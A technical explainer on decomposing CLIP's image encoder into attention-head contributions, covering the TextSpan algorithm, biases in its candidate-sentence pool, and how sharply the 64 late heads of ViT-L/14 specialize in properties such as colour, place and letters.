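# Text Descriptions of CLIP's Attention Heads and How Far the Heads Specialize in Properties

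## CLIP, its attention heads, and how a head's output can be compared with text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that turns images and sentences into vectors in one shared space, where an image lies close to the sentences that describe it. OpenAI released it in 2021, and many systems that classify, search or generate images now build on it. CLIP's image half contains a hundred or more small parallel units, called attention heads, and each adds a piece to the final vector. Researchers can map a single head's piece into the shared space and compare it with sentences there.

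In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, published in October 2023, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt of UC Berkeley used a greedy algorithm called TextSpan to pick text descriptions for each head. For some heads, nearly all the descriptions concerned one property, such as colour or the number of objects. It is less clear how sharp this specialization is and whether it depends on the model's size or training data. The first comparison across models, *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, followed in September 2024. Researchers still use the approach, though *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, from November 2026, describes the behaviour of individual heads as underexplored.

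### Two encoders and one space

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length (768 numbers in the version called ViT-L/14). OpenAI's researchers described the training method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They fed the network batches of 32,768 images with their captions and compared every image in a batch with every caption. Only 32,768 of the roughly one billion pairings in each batch are correct. Training increases the similarity of the correct pairs and decreases that of all the others, which is why the method is called "contrastive".

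The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If M(I) is the vector for image I and T(t) the vector for text t, then

sim(I, t) = ⟨M(I), T(t)⟩ / (‖M(I)‖ · ‖T(t)‖)

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up) and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

A trained CLIP can classify images "zero-shot", meaning without further training on the task. OpenAI's introduction to the model, *CLIP*, gives the example of telling dogs from cats. The model encodes the picture and the texts "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then chooses the text whose encoding is more similar to the picture's. Zero-shot accuracy is usually measured on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and OpenAI's ViT-L/14 classifies 75.5% of them correctly.

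### Inside the image encoder

The image encoders discussed here are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. In ViT-L/14 the patches are 14 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 of them. The model also adds one extra vector to the sequence, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. The encoder's output is computed from the final value of the class token alone.

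The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in ViT-L/14. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network), which processes each position separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vectors it receives. The running total is called the residual stream, and the decomposition relies on it being a sum.

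An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, 16 per layer in ViT-L/14. For the class token, each head computes a set of weights over all positions, which sum to 1 and determine how much each patch counts. The head also multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix, the value-output matrix W_VO, which determines what information moves. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) compares the weights to a router. In its example, the weights route information from an "apple" patch to the class token, and W_VO determines that this information is redness.

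### From the final vector back to a single head

Since every block only adds to the residual stream, the class token's final vector equals its starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks added to it along the way. A last matrix P, also learned in training, projects this vector into the shared space; in ViT-L/14 it takes 1,024 numbers to 768. P is linear, so projecting the sum gives the same result as projecting every term and then adding:

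M(I) = P·z_start + Σ P·(attention outputs) + Σ P·(MLP outputs)

with both sums running over the layers. An attention output splits further. At the class token it is a sum over heads and, within each head, a sum over positions i. Each term of that inner sum is α_i·W_VO·z_i, where z_i is the vector at position i as it enters the block (after a normalization step), and α_i is the head's weight for that position. For ViT-L/14 this comes to 24 layers × 16 heads × 257 positions, or 98,688 separate vectors. Adding up the positions for one head gives the quantity that the rest of the work depends on, the head contribution:

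c_head = Σ_i P·α_i·W_VO·z_i

The formulas leave out one step, a layer normalization just before P. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation for each image, absorb the scaling into P, and split the remaining shift equally among the head-and-position terms, so the sum stays exact.

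The head contribution is a vector of 768 entries in the shared space, so it has an inner product with any text vector. Because the inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, an image's score against "a photo of a dog" is the sum of all the contributions' scores against that sentence, apart from a division by the vectors' lengths. A head whose contribution points towards "dog" raises this sum by its own score.

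These scores are an uncertain guide to meaning because CLIP was trained to compare whole images with captions, not the outputs of individual heads. The direction of a head's contribution therefore need not match any sentence a person would recognise. Image and text vectors also tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, and Gentile and colleagues correct for this gap before comparing them.

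In ViT-L/14, a head's W_VO is the product of two thinner matrices with an inner width of 64. Ignoring normalization, the head's contributions can therefore vary only within a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional space, whatever images it receives. This limit matters when judging how many descriptions a head needs.

The same algebra works for CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older convolutional design, because these encoders end in a single attention layer. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) writes out the sum and notes that such a model has few heads and many concepts to represent, so each head must represent several. A vision transformer has more heads, but each of them probably has to represent several concepts too.

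### Direct effects, ablation and the last four layers

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the final vector itself. To find out which direct effects matter, researchers replace them and measure how far accuracy falls. Mean-ablation replaces a direct effect with its average over a dataset. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) explains that this removes what the head contributes for a particular image and keeps its average effect. Zero-ablation replaces the contribution with zero, so it removes the average too. Removing the average shifts every image's vector by the same amount, which can change predictions even if the head carried no information about the image. Mean-ablation is therefore the cleaner test, but authors do not always distinguish the two. Gandelsman and colleagues describe removing heads as mean-ablation in their main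 text and as zeroing in an appendix.

Their first experiment mean-ablated the direct effects of all MLP blocks at once in three models, using averages taken over ImageNet's validation images. Accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14, from 77.95% to 76.30% in the larger ViT-H/14, and from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smaller ViT-B/16. They then mean-ablated the attention blocks cumulatively, starting from the first layer. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, then collapsed. They also removed the part of the attention output that the class token draws from itself. This lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so most of the heads' contribution comes from the image patches.

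On this basis they confined their analysis to the heads of the last four layers. Most later authors have made the same choice, including Gentile and colleagues in 2026. It seems reasonable, but four layers are a third of ViT-B/16 and only an eighth of ViT-H/14. The choice also rests on ImageNet accuracy, and because most ImageNet classes are objects or animals, a layer that mainly contributed letters or counts might look dispensable.

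The method also deliberately makes a larger omission. It leaves out indirect effects, which are everything a component does by changing the input to later layers. An MLP block in the middle of the network may add almost nothing to the final vector and still affect what the late heads pick up. The same team showed this in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024), which traced the path from single MLP neurons through the later attention heads to the output of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Mean-ablating that path for all the neurons of layer 9 left ImageNet accuracy at 29.6%. Layers 8 to 10 mattered most, and they are just before or among the attention layers with the strongest direct effects.

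Switching a component off inside the running network and watching the output is not enough either. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of the same layer-9 neurons with their averages and let the rest of the network respond, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the milder drop to self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the missing component. So when the direct-effect method marks a head as a colour head, colour information reaches the output through that head, but the network may have computed the colour several layers earlier.

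Researchers who want better performance and don't need labels have searched the whole encoder. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) ablated each of the 144 heads in a base-size CLIP one at a time and found that removing some of them improved image-text retrieval, by up to 1.2% in mean recall.

### The models and their training data

Each model's name gives the encoder's size (B for base, L for large, H for huge) and the patch width in pixels. Smaller patches mean more patches per image, which takes more computation. The layer and head counts below follow Dosovitskiy and colleagues, and the sizes of the shared space come from *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022). Patch counts are for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

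| Model | Patches | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in last four layers | Dimensions of shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 49 | 12 | 12 | 48 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | 196 | 12 | 12 | 48 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | 256 | 24 | 16 | 64 | 768 |
| ViT-H/14 | 256 | 32 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

L22.H8 stands for head 8 of layer 22, with both counted from 0, so the last four layers of ViT-L/14 are layers 20 to 23.

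OpenAI trained its models on 400 million image-text pairs from the web and has never released this data. The main public alternative is LAION-2B, which consists of the 2.32 billion English pairs among the 5.85 billion in *LAION-5B* (2022). Cherti and colleagues used it to train models with the same architectures in OpenCLIP, an open-source version of the training code. The 2023 decomposition used these OpenCLIP models, while the 2024 comparison covered the B/32, B/16 and L/14 models from both OpenAI and OpenCLIP.

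A third training set, DataComp-1B, came out of a project to test how the choice of data affects the trained model. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, built it by filtering a pool of 12.8 billion pairs down to 1.4 billion. In their comparison of ViT-L/14 models that each saw 13 billion training samples, ImageNet accuracy was 73.1% with LAION-2B, 75.5% with OpenAI's data and 79.2% with DataComp-1B.

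Training data can affect which tasks a model does well, as well as its overall performance. The LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14, trained on 13 billion samples, trails OpenAI's by more than two points on ImageNet but is better at finding the image that belongs to a caption. On a standard test, the right image is among its top five results in 69.2% of cases, against 61.1% for OpenAI's model. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the difference, since the architectures are identical and changing the batch size in control runs had little effect. If they are right, the heads could plausibly specialize differently as well, which is a reason to compare models trained on different data. The datasets are not wholly independent, however, because *LAION-5B* used an earlier CLIP model to filter the image-text pairs on which the OpenCLIP models trained.

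## TextSpan: choosing text descriptions that span a head's output

TextSpan works on one attention head at a time. It takes the head's contributions for a set of images, plus a fixed list of sentences called the candidate pool, and returns a short list of sentences from the pool in the order it selected them. Gandelsman and colleagues ran it on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. For L22.H8, which they called a head for letters, the list begins with "A photo with the letter V", followed by the same sentence for F, D, T and X.

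TextSpan links heads to sentences but assigns no concept label, as *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) notes. In the 2023 work, the researchers read the lists of sentences and named the heads' roles, such as "letters", by hand. A claim that a head specializes in letters therefore depends on how the algorithm ranks sentences, which sentences are in the pool, and how the person reading the list interprets it.

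### The objective, and why principal components are not enough

Let c_1, …, c_K be one head's contributions for K images, and c_avg their average. A set S of sentences from the pool has a span, which consists of every vector that one can build by adding up multiples of their text vectors. The variance that S explains is

V(S) = (1/K) Σ_k ‖Proj_S(c_k − c_avg)‖²

where Proj_S replaces a vector with the closest point in the span. If a head's contributions differ from image to image only in directions that the sentences cover, V(S) equals the head's total variance. If the contributions vary only at right angles to every sentence, it is zero. The aim is to find the m sentences in the pool with the largest V(S).

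The formula subtracts the average, so it ignores anything a head adds equally to all images. For example, a head that shifted every image's representation equally towards "photograph" would not get the label "photograph" for that shift. This matches mean-ablation, which leaves the average in place.

Principal component analysis (PCA) would solve the problem exactly if the directions didn't have to come from sentences. It uses a standard matrix computation to find, all at once, the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. But a principal component of a head is a list of 768 numbers and has no text description. One could look up the sentence nearest to each component, though even that sentence might point in a quite different direction.

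Restricting the choice to a pool ensures that the result consists of sentences, but the exact solution is no longer available. The 2023 pool has 3,498 sentences, which allow more than four quadrillion different sets of five and about 10^130 sets of sixty. TextSpan therefore searches greedily. It takes the best single sentence, removes what that sentence covers, and repeats the search on the rest. Sixty rounds require at most about 210,000 scores per head. The algorithm never reconsiders a choice, so it can miss the best set. For the same reason, the first five sentences of a run with m = 60 are the same as those of a run with m = 5. Gandelsman and colleagues tried values of m from 10 to 60 and printed the first five sentences for each head.

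PCA remains useful as a ceiling, because no m sentences can explain more variance than the first m principal components.

### The algorithm, line by line

The contributions go into a matrix C with one row per image, and the text vectors into a matrix R with one row per sentence.

Before the first round, the algorithm projects every row of R onto the span of the rows of C, the part of the shared space that the head's output occupies. Because a head's contributions vary in at most about 64 dimensions, much of a sentence's vector can lie in directions that the head cannot produce. The projection discards that part, which may leave a much shorter vector.

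Each round then has these steps:

1. Multiply R by the transpose of C. The result, D, holds the inner product of every sentence with the head's contribution for every image.
2. For each sentence, compute the variance of its inner products over the images. This variance is the sentence's score.
3. Add the sentence with the highest score to the list, and call its row of R the vector r.
4. Subtract from each row c of C its component along r, which is (⟨c, r⟩ / ‖r‖²)·r. Add the same component to a second matrix, C′, which starts at zero.
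5. Subtract from each row of R its component along r in the same way.

After m rounds, the algorithm returns the list of sentences and C′. Each row of C′ is the part of a head contribution that lies in the span of the chosen directions. Replacing the original contributions with these rows tests how much of CLIP's accuracy remains.

The subtraction keeps the list varied. Without it, the second description chosen would usually be the runner-up from the first round, which is often close to a paraphrase of the winner. For example, once the algorithm has subtracted the direction of "Image with a red color", a sentence about scarlet scores low.

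### A worked example

For example, a head's contributions might vary in only two dimensions, with centred values of (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for four images. The total variance is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The pool contains three descriptions, whose vectors after projection are (0.8, 0.6) for "red", (0.6, 0) for "blue" and (0, 1) for "round".

The inner products of "red" with the four images are 1.6, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.6. Their mean is zero, so the variance is the average of their squares: (2.56 + 2.56 + 0.36 + 0.36)/4 = 1.46. The same calculation gives 0.72 for "blue" and 0.5 for "round", so TextSpan chooses "red", which has the largest variance.

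The algorithm now subtracts the "red" component from every image and every remaining description. The first image, (2, 0), loses 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.28, 0.96) and becomes (0.72, −0.96). The third, (0, 1), becomes (−0.48, 0.64). All four images now lie on the line through the origin and (−0.6, 0.8), and their remaining variance is 2.5 − 1.46 = 1.04. The two remaining descriptions also lie on that line, but the vector for "blue" is now short.

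| Description | Projected vector | Score in round 1 | Variance along its direction | Vector after removal of "red" | Score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | 1.46 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "blue" | (0.6, 0) | 0.72 | 2.00 | (0.216, −0.288) | 0.13 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | (−0.48, 0.64) | 0.67 |

The algorithm returns the list "red", "round", in that order. A user who wants the single most informative direction gets "red", which explains 1.46 of the total 2.5, although "blue" would have explained 2.0, as much as the first principal component.

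### Reading the list with care

"Blue" lost because its vector is short. The variance of the contributions along a vector r is the variance of the inner products divided by ‖r‖², and the published pseudocode leaves out the division. For "blue", 0.72 divided by 0.36 gives 2.0. So the score in the pseudocode is not the variance that the algorithm removes when it selects a sentence, and the search is not quite a greedy version of the stated objective. (An implementation could add the division.)

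The undivided score can be defended, though. If all text vectors have length 1 before the projection, the length afterwards measures how much of a sentence lies in the space spanned by the head's outputs. "Blue", at 0.6, keeps 36% of its squared length. The direction (1, 0) therefore has a cosine of only 0.6 with the full sentence, which makes "blue" a rather poor label for it. For unit-length texts, the score in the first round also equals the variance that the full, unprojected text vector explains, and the formula for V(S) uses those full vectors. The mismatch arises because the algorithm then removes the projected direction. In later rounds it arises either way, since earlier removals have shortened the texts. Dividing would also create a new problem. In the second round of the example, "blue" and "round" would tie at 1.04 because both lie on the same line, although "blue" has a length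 of 0.36 left and "round" has 0.8. On balance, the undivided score seems a sensible rule for finding sentences that suit a head, but it is weaker for finding the few directions that explain most of the head's variance, which is the purpose the paper gives for it.

Each description after the first labels a direction that can differ from the description's own vector, because TextSpan first removes the components along the descriptions already chosen. Removing "red" from "round" leaves a remainder that points along (−0.6, 0.8). This direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the projected vector for "round", an angle of about 37 degrees, and a cosine of −0.6 with "blue". An image that scores high on this axis is therefore round and also rather un-blue, although the axis is labeled only "round".

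The letters head shows how this could matter. Its first five sentences differ in one character, so their text vectors presumably have much in common. Removing "A photo with the letter V" would also remove most of what they share, and what is left of the sentence about F would mainly distinguish F from V. If so, the first label stands for something like "there are letters here", and the later ones for differences between letters. Labels far down a list deserve even less trust, because by the sixtieth round the algorithm has removed 59 of roughly 64 dimensions, and the winning sentence describes whatever is left in the last few.

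Variance also ignores sign. The first two images in the example score +1.6 and −1.6 on "red", and both count equally in its favour, so a description pointing the opposite way would have had the same score. A label therefore marks an axis along which images differ, not necessarily something the head detects. The low end of a "red" axis might hold green images or images with no strong colour, and TextSpan doesn't name that end. To account for this, some of Gandelsman and colleagues' heatmaps show, for each head, both the description with the largest coefficient and the one with the most negative. A later algorithm, COMP, which Gentile and colleagues use on the weights, allows only non-negative coefficients, so a concept counts only if the direction points towards it.

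The scores also depend on the images. Without the first two images in the example, "round" would score highest for the same head, with 1 against 0.36 for "red" and 0 for "blue". Gentile and colleagues object to all methods that rely on activations because a head can get the wrong label when the images lack some class of concept. If no image contained musical notation, for example, a head that responds to it would look inactive or would get a label for some secondary activity.

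### The kinship with matching pursuit

Matching pursuit is an established signal-processing technique that repeatedly chooses the best-matching item from a fixed dictionary and subtracts it. The version closest to TextSpan is Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP), which looks for one small set of dictionary items that suits many signals at once. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) gives the formulas for SOMP and applies it to the attention heads of models that generate text.

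SOMP starts from a matrix H with one row per sample and a dictionary with one row d_j per item. It approximates every row of H by a weighted sum of the same few dictionary rows. In each round it selects the item

j* = argmax_j Σ_k |⟨d_j, r_k⟩|

where r_k is the residual, the part of sample k that the approximation does not yet cover. It then recomputes the weights of all the items selected so far by least squares, which means choosing the weights that make the squared error as small as possible. The new errors become the residuals for the next round.

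TextSpan's subtractions give the same result without such a refitting step. Because it removes each chosen direction from the texts as well as from the contributions, every new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Subtracting the components along perpendicular directions one at a time leaves the same residual as subtracting the joint projection onto all of them, and least squares computes that joint projection. For the first image of the example, TextSpan builds (2, 0) from 1.6 times "red" and −1.5 times the remainder of "round". A least-squares refit builds it from 2.5 times "red" and −1.5 times the whole of "round". The weights on "red" differ because "round" overlaps with it.

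The algebra also helps justify the undivided score. After each round, the contributions have no component left along the chosen direction, so their inner products with a full text vector and with its remainder are equal. "Round" would therefore have scored 0.67 in the second round even if the algorithm had never changed R. The fifth step affects which direction the algorithm removes next, but not which sentence it chooses. TextSpan thus scores the original sentences against the residual in every round, as SOMP does. Matching pursuit normally needs no division because its dictionary items have equal length.

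The two methods differ in how they add up the evidence over samples. SOMP, in the form that Basile and colleagues give, sums absolute values, while TextSpan takes a variance and so sums squares after subtracting the mean. Squares give more weight to a few strong responses. Suppose one sentence scores +1 or −1 on each of 100 images, and another scores +5 or −5 on ten of them and zero on the rest, with positive and negative scores in balance. The absolute sums are 100 and 50, so SOMP selects the first sentence, but the variances are 1 and 2.5, so TextSpan selects the second. TextSpan is therefore more likely than SOMP to label a head with something rare that it responds to strongly. TextSpan also adds a step to basic SOMP by first projecting the texts onto the head's output space. This keeps the approximation within the space the head can reach, and each selection usually removes more variance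 than the full text vector would.

Basile and colleagues use a different dictionary, the model's unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model can produce. When the language model Mistral-7B was given trivia questions, the five tokens selected for one head were December, July, April, October and February. Basile and colleagues also compared SOMP with the Logit Lens, an older tool used to interpret an internal vector by taking its inner products with the same matrix. This amounts to a single step of matching pursuit on one example. Applied directly to the heads, the Logit Lens gave noisier and highly redundant lists, which is some evidence that the subtraction step is useful.

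They also test heads for a chosen property. They restrict the dictionary to words for that property, such as country names, run SOMP (typically for 50 rounds), and record what fraction of the head's variance those words explain. This gives each head a score for each property, without anyone having to read a list of words and decide what they have in common. The score still depends on the choice of words, because a longer and more varied list will explain more variance whatever the words mean. A measure of this kind looks like a useful complement to TextSpan for CLIP, because someone has to interpret the lists that TextSpan produces.

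### The candidate pool

TextSpan can only return sentences already in its pool. For the 2023 pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for the characteristics one would use to explain a photograph. They asked for short, generic descriptions that could apply to images of many categories, without repetition. Each description was to present one characteristic, without joining two concepts with "or" or "and". The prompt included examples such as "An image with cold green tones", "Warm indoor scene" and "A photo that presents anger".

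These instructions affect which descriptions TextSpan can find. If a head responded to red cars, but not to redness or cars alone, no single sentence would describe it unless ChatGPT had failed to follow the instructions. The head would probably get one description about colour and another about vehicles, and a reader would conclude that it responds to each separately. The sample phrases in the prompt also affect the results. One of them, "Wildlife in their natural habitat", is among the first five descriptions of L21.H15. The researchers did not remove every faulty entry. The top description of L20.H3 is the garbled "Intrica wood carvingte", which TextSpan could select because it compares vectors and does not check whether a sentence makes sense.

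The way the pool grew is a more serious concern. After a first run, the researchers prompted ChatGPT for more examples of patterns they had found in the results, such as colours and letters, which brought the pool to 3,498 sentences. This is understandable, since a head that varies along many colours needs many colour sentences to describe it. But it gave the properties they had already noticed an advantage over the others.

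Part of the advantage is a closer fit. Suppose that a head's output varies equally, with a variance of 1, along a colour axis and a material axis. The pool has one colour sentence with a cosine of 0.7 to the colour axis and one material sentence with a cosine of 0.8 to the material axis. If the text vectors have length 1 and the rest of each vector lies outside the head's output space, the sentences score 0.49 and 0.64, so the material sentence comes first. If fifty more colour sentences are added and the best has a cosine of 0.9 to the colour axis, it scores 0.81, and the head's first label becomes a colour even though the head has not changed.

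The pool also limits how many of a head's top descriptions can share a property. Readers judge specialization by that number. If the pool had only two sentences about materials, a pure materials head could have at most two of them among its first five descriptions. The other three would be about something else, so the head would look mixed. A colour head, with dozens of sentences available, could fill all five places and look sharply specialized.

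This bias has a limited effect because a sentence scores only by the variance it explains in a head's output. Adding colour sentences to the pool could not give a long run of colour labels to a head whose output has nothing to do with colour. The additions are more likely to have made real patterns look cleaner than to have created false ones, but they do weaken comparisons between properties. Colours and letters may appear as clear roles, while other properties appear in fragments, partly because the researchers asked for more sentences about colours and letters. A fairer test would fix the pool before anyone looked at the heads, with equal numbers of sentences per property.

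Gandelsman and colleagues also tried other pools, including the 3,498 most common English words and 3,498 random vectors with no text behind them. They built a larger pool of 28,767 distinct sentences by asking ChatGPT for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class without naming the class. They compared the pools by classification accuracy after projection. The large pool did better than the general one with short lists and about as well with 60 descriptions per head. This comparison doesn't show whether the same heads would keep the same roles under a different pool, which matters more for the question of specialization.

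Gentile and colleagues criticize the 2023 pool as small and highly curated. They argue that its short image descriptions tend to give broad summaries of a scene and miss fine-grained attributes. They compare it with three others: 15,000 frequent words and word pairs from image captions, the 153,000 entries of the dictionary WordNet, and 1.35 million concepts from ConceptNet, a multilingual database of general knowledge. When they rebuilt the main directions of the heads' weight matrices in ViT-L/14 from small numbers of concepts, ConceptNet gave the closest match with every method they tried. But ConceptNet is almost 400 times as large as the 2023 pool, so it offers many more chances of a close match, including accidental ones. A closer match also doesn't establish that the head responds to the matching concept.

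Their objection about missing content is harder to dismiss, because the 2023 pool excludes unsafe material and Gentile and colleagues found directions in CLIP's weights that encode nudity and violence. TextSpan always returns a full list, so for a head that varied mostly along such a direction, it would return whichever harmless sentences scored highest. Gandelsman and colleagues also mention gaps in the pool as one possible reason some heads show no clear role.

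## What the descriptions say: reading and checking the labels of 64 heads

The 64 lists that Gandelsman and colleagues printed for the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14 differ greatly in coherence. Some are very uniform, including the eight in the table below.

| Head | Property | Some of the first five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| L22.H1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
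| L22.H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", and the same for F and D |
| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3", "The number fifteen" |
| L21.H11 | Places | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| L22.H11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| L22.H6 | Animals | "Curious wildlife", "Majestic soaring birds", "An image with dogs" |
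| L22.H7 | Seasons | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves", "A photo taken in the summer" |
| L22.H0 | Textures | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |

The seasons head shows why such lists are persuasive. Its first four descriptions cover winter, spring, autumn and summer. Because TextSpan subtracts what each description accounts for before picking the next, a head that only separated snow from greenery would probably have had little seasonal variation left after one or two rounds. The fifth description, "Posed shot", is unrelated to seasons.

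Other lists look almost like random draws from the pool. L21.H4 has dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and ancient castle walls. L20.H5 has Samoa, urban nostalgia, the letter K, the Colorado Rockies and "Serendipitous discovery". L22.H9 has food, soap bubbles, a music performance, an embrace and futuristic technology. The researchers acknowledge such cases and claim specific roles only for some heads.

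### All 64 heads, sorted by one rule

The tally below is this report's own, because Gandelsman and colleagues don't count the clear and unclear heads. It uses thirteen properties: place, colour, pattern (including texture and material), shape, man-made objects, animals, people, number, letters, seasons, natural features, visual style and mood. "Place" covers both named locations and kinds of setting, such as an airport terminal. A description counts towards a property if it is mainly about that property, and it can count towards two, as "Image with three people" does for people and number. Decorative adjectives such as "serene" and "vibrant" don't count.

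A head is clear if at least four of its five descriptions share a property, leaning if exactly three do, and mixed otherwise.

| Layer | Clear (4 or 5 of 5) | Leaning (3 of 5) | Mixed (2 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **3 heads.** Number: H4. Place: H6, H8 | **8 heads.** Place: H0, H1, H2, H9, H15. Objects: H10. Style: H11, H13 | **5 heads.** H3, H5, H7, H12, H14 |
| 21 | **8 heads.** Colour: H0, H9. Place: H1, H11, H13. People: H2, H10. Objects: H7 | **4 heads.** Place: H3, H8, H14, H15 | **4 heads.** H4, H5, H6, H12 |
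| 22 | **11 heads.** Pattern: H0. Shape: H1. Place: H2, H12, H13. Objects: H3. Animals: H6. Seasons: H7. Letters: H8. Colour: H10, H11 | **2 heads.** Colour: H14. Mood: H15 | **3 heads.** H4, H5, H9 |
| 23 | **10 heads.** Animals: H2. Place: H3, H6. People: H4. Natural features: H5. Objects: H7. Colour: H8. Number: H10. Pattern: H12. Style: H13 | **3 heads.** Pattern: H0. Animals: H14. People: H15 | **3 heads.** H1, H9, H11 |

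By this rule, 32 of the 64 late heads have a clear label, 17 lean towards a property and 15 are mixed. The number of clear heads would fall to 19 if all five descriptions had to match. If "place" were instead split into named locations and kinds of setting, L20.H8, L21.H13 and L22.H12 would no longer have clear labels, leaving 29 heads that do. A second reader would probably also move a few heads between the leaning and mixed groups. For example, L20.H2 leans towards place only if "Desert sandstorm" counts as a setting.

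The strict count is close to the 21 heads (32.8%) reported in *Pruning the Paradox*, which used three language models to judge the same model's heads and counted those with five matching descriptions. But those 21 include L20.H14, L21.H5 and L22.H5, whose labels are "Descriptions", "Descriptive" and "Visual". These labels are so vague that they fit almost any sentence about a photograph, and all three heads are mixed under the rule used here.

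The leaning group is weaker evidence of specialization than its size suggests, because nine of its 17 heads lean towards place. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the sentences in the pool were about places. Five sentences drawn at random would then include exactly three about places 13% of the time, or for eight or nine heads out of 64. They would include four or five only 3% of the time, or for about two heads, whereas the table has ten clear place heads. The comparison is rough because TextSpan doesn't draw at random, but a list with three place sentences is still weak evidence of specialization, while a list with five is hard to explain by chance.

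Only three of the 16 heads in layer 20 are clear, compared with eight of the 16 in layer 21 and 21 of the 32 in layers 22 and 23. A plausible reason is that much of the layer 20 heads' effect on the final vector comes through the three layers that follow. Their direct contributions may then be partly a by-product, and training would do less to align them with text. The lists can't confirm this because they describe only direct contributions.

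A more automatic way to sort heads comes from Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, who used head roles to decide which parts of a ViT-B/16 should receive new information when they adapted the model to a task. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers, converted the phrases into vectors with a separate language model, and let a clustering algorithm group them. It found 12 groups, including location, text, animal and emotion. For each head they then computed the Concept Entropy

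H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j

where p_j is the fraction of the head's phrases that lie closest to group j. With five phrases, H is 0 if all fall in one group, 0.72 if four do, 1.37 if three do and the other two each fall elsewhere, and 2.32 if all five differ. Low values mark "attribute heads", intermediate values "mixed heads" and high values "generalization heads".

This removes the reader's discretion in judging each phrase, but some choices remain. The clustering determines which phrases belong together, and the formula assigns each phrase to its nearest group even when none is close. Any bias in the pool also carries over, because the method starts from TextSpan's output.

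### Several heads for one property

Several heads can specialize in the same property. Five clear heads concern colour: L21.H0, L21.H9, L22.H10, L22.H11 and L23.H8. They may cover different parts of the colour range. L22.H11's descriptions are mostly of greys, sepia, white and black-and-white, while L21.H9's include blue, purple, pink and orange. But L21.H9's fifth description is "Timeless black and white", and L22.H10's fifth is sepia, after four hues, so any such division is loose.

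The overlap among place heads is more striking. L21.H1 and L22.H13 share three of their five descriptions: the southeastern United States, the Netherlands and the Australian bushlands. L21.H11 and L23.H6 share two, Alberta and the Arizona desert. The descriptions come from a pool of 3,498 sentences, so two unrelated heads would rarely share two or three, and the heads in each pair very probably vary along similar directions. Removal tests would be needed to show whether one head in a pair could stand in for the other.

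The location heads also seem to fall into two groups. The descriptions of L21.H1, L21.H11, L22.H13 and L23.H6 are all named parts of the world. L22.H2 and L23.H3 have only types of setting, such as a subway station, a park or a city square. Gandelsman and colleagues make the same distinction between "geolocation" and "image-location" heads. Many of the places in the first group aren't recognisable landmarks, so these heads may respond to vegetation, light or building style, but the descriptions don't show which.

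One shared description is weaker evidence that heads are alike than three. "An image with dogs" is among the first five descriptions for six heads (L21.H2, L21.H4, L22.H4, L22.H6, L23.H2 and L23.H14), but only two of these are clear animal heads. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, so if TextSpan ran on ImageNet photographs, the difference between dogs and everything else would account for a lot of the variation in any head that was at all sensitive to it.

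### Errors in the published labels

The paper's main table and its appendix give different descriptions for L23.H12, the texture head. In the main table, its five descriptions begin with pointillism, woven baskets and barcodes. The appendix lists the same five under L22.H0, and lists polka dots, stripes, checks, pointillism and the Galápagos Islands under L23.H12.

The appendix is almost certainly right. Gandelsman and colleagues show the images that score highest on the top description of L23.H12, which they give as "Image with polka dot patterns". Their heatmaps for the same head also use the checkered, striped and polka-dot descriptions. Both heads concern pattern, so the error has little effect on the argument, but it matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the list or remove a particular head.

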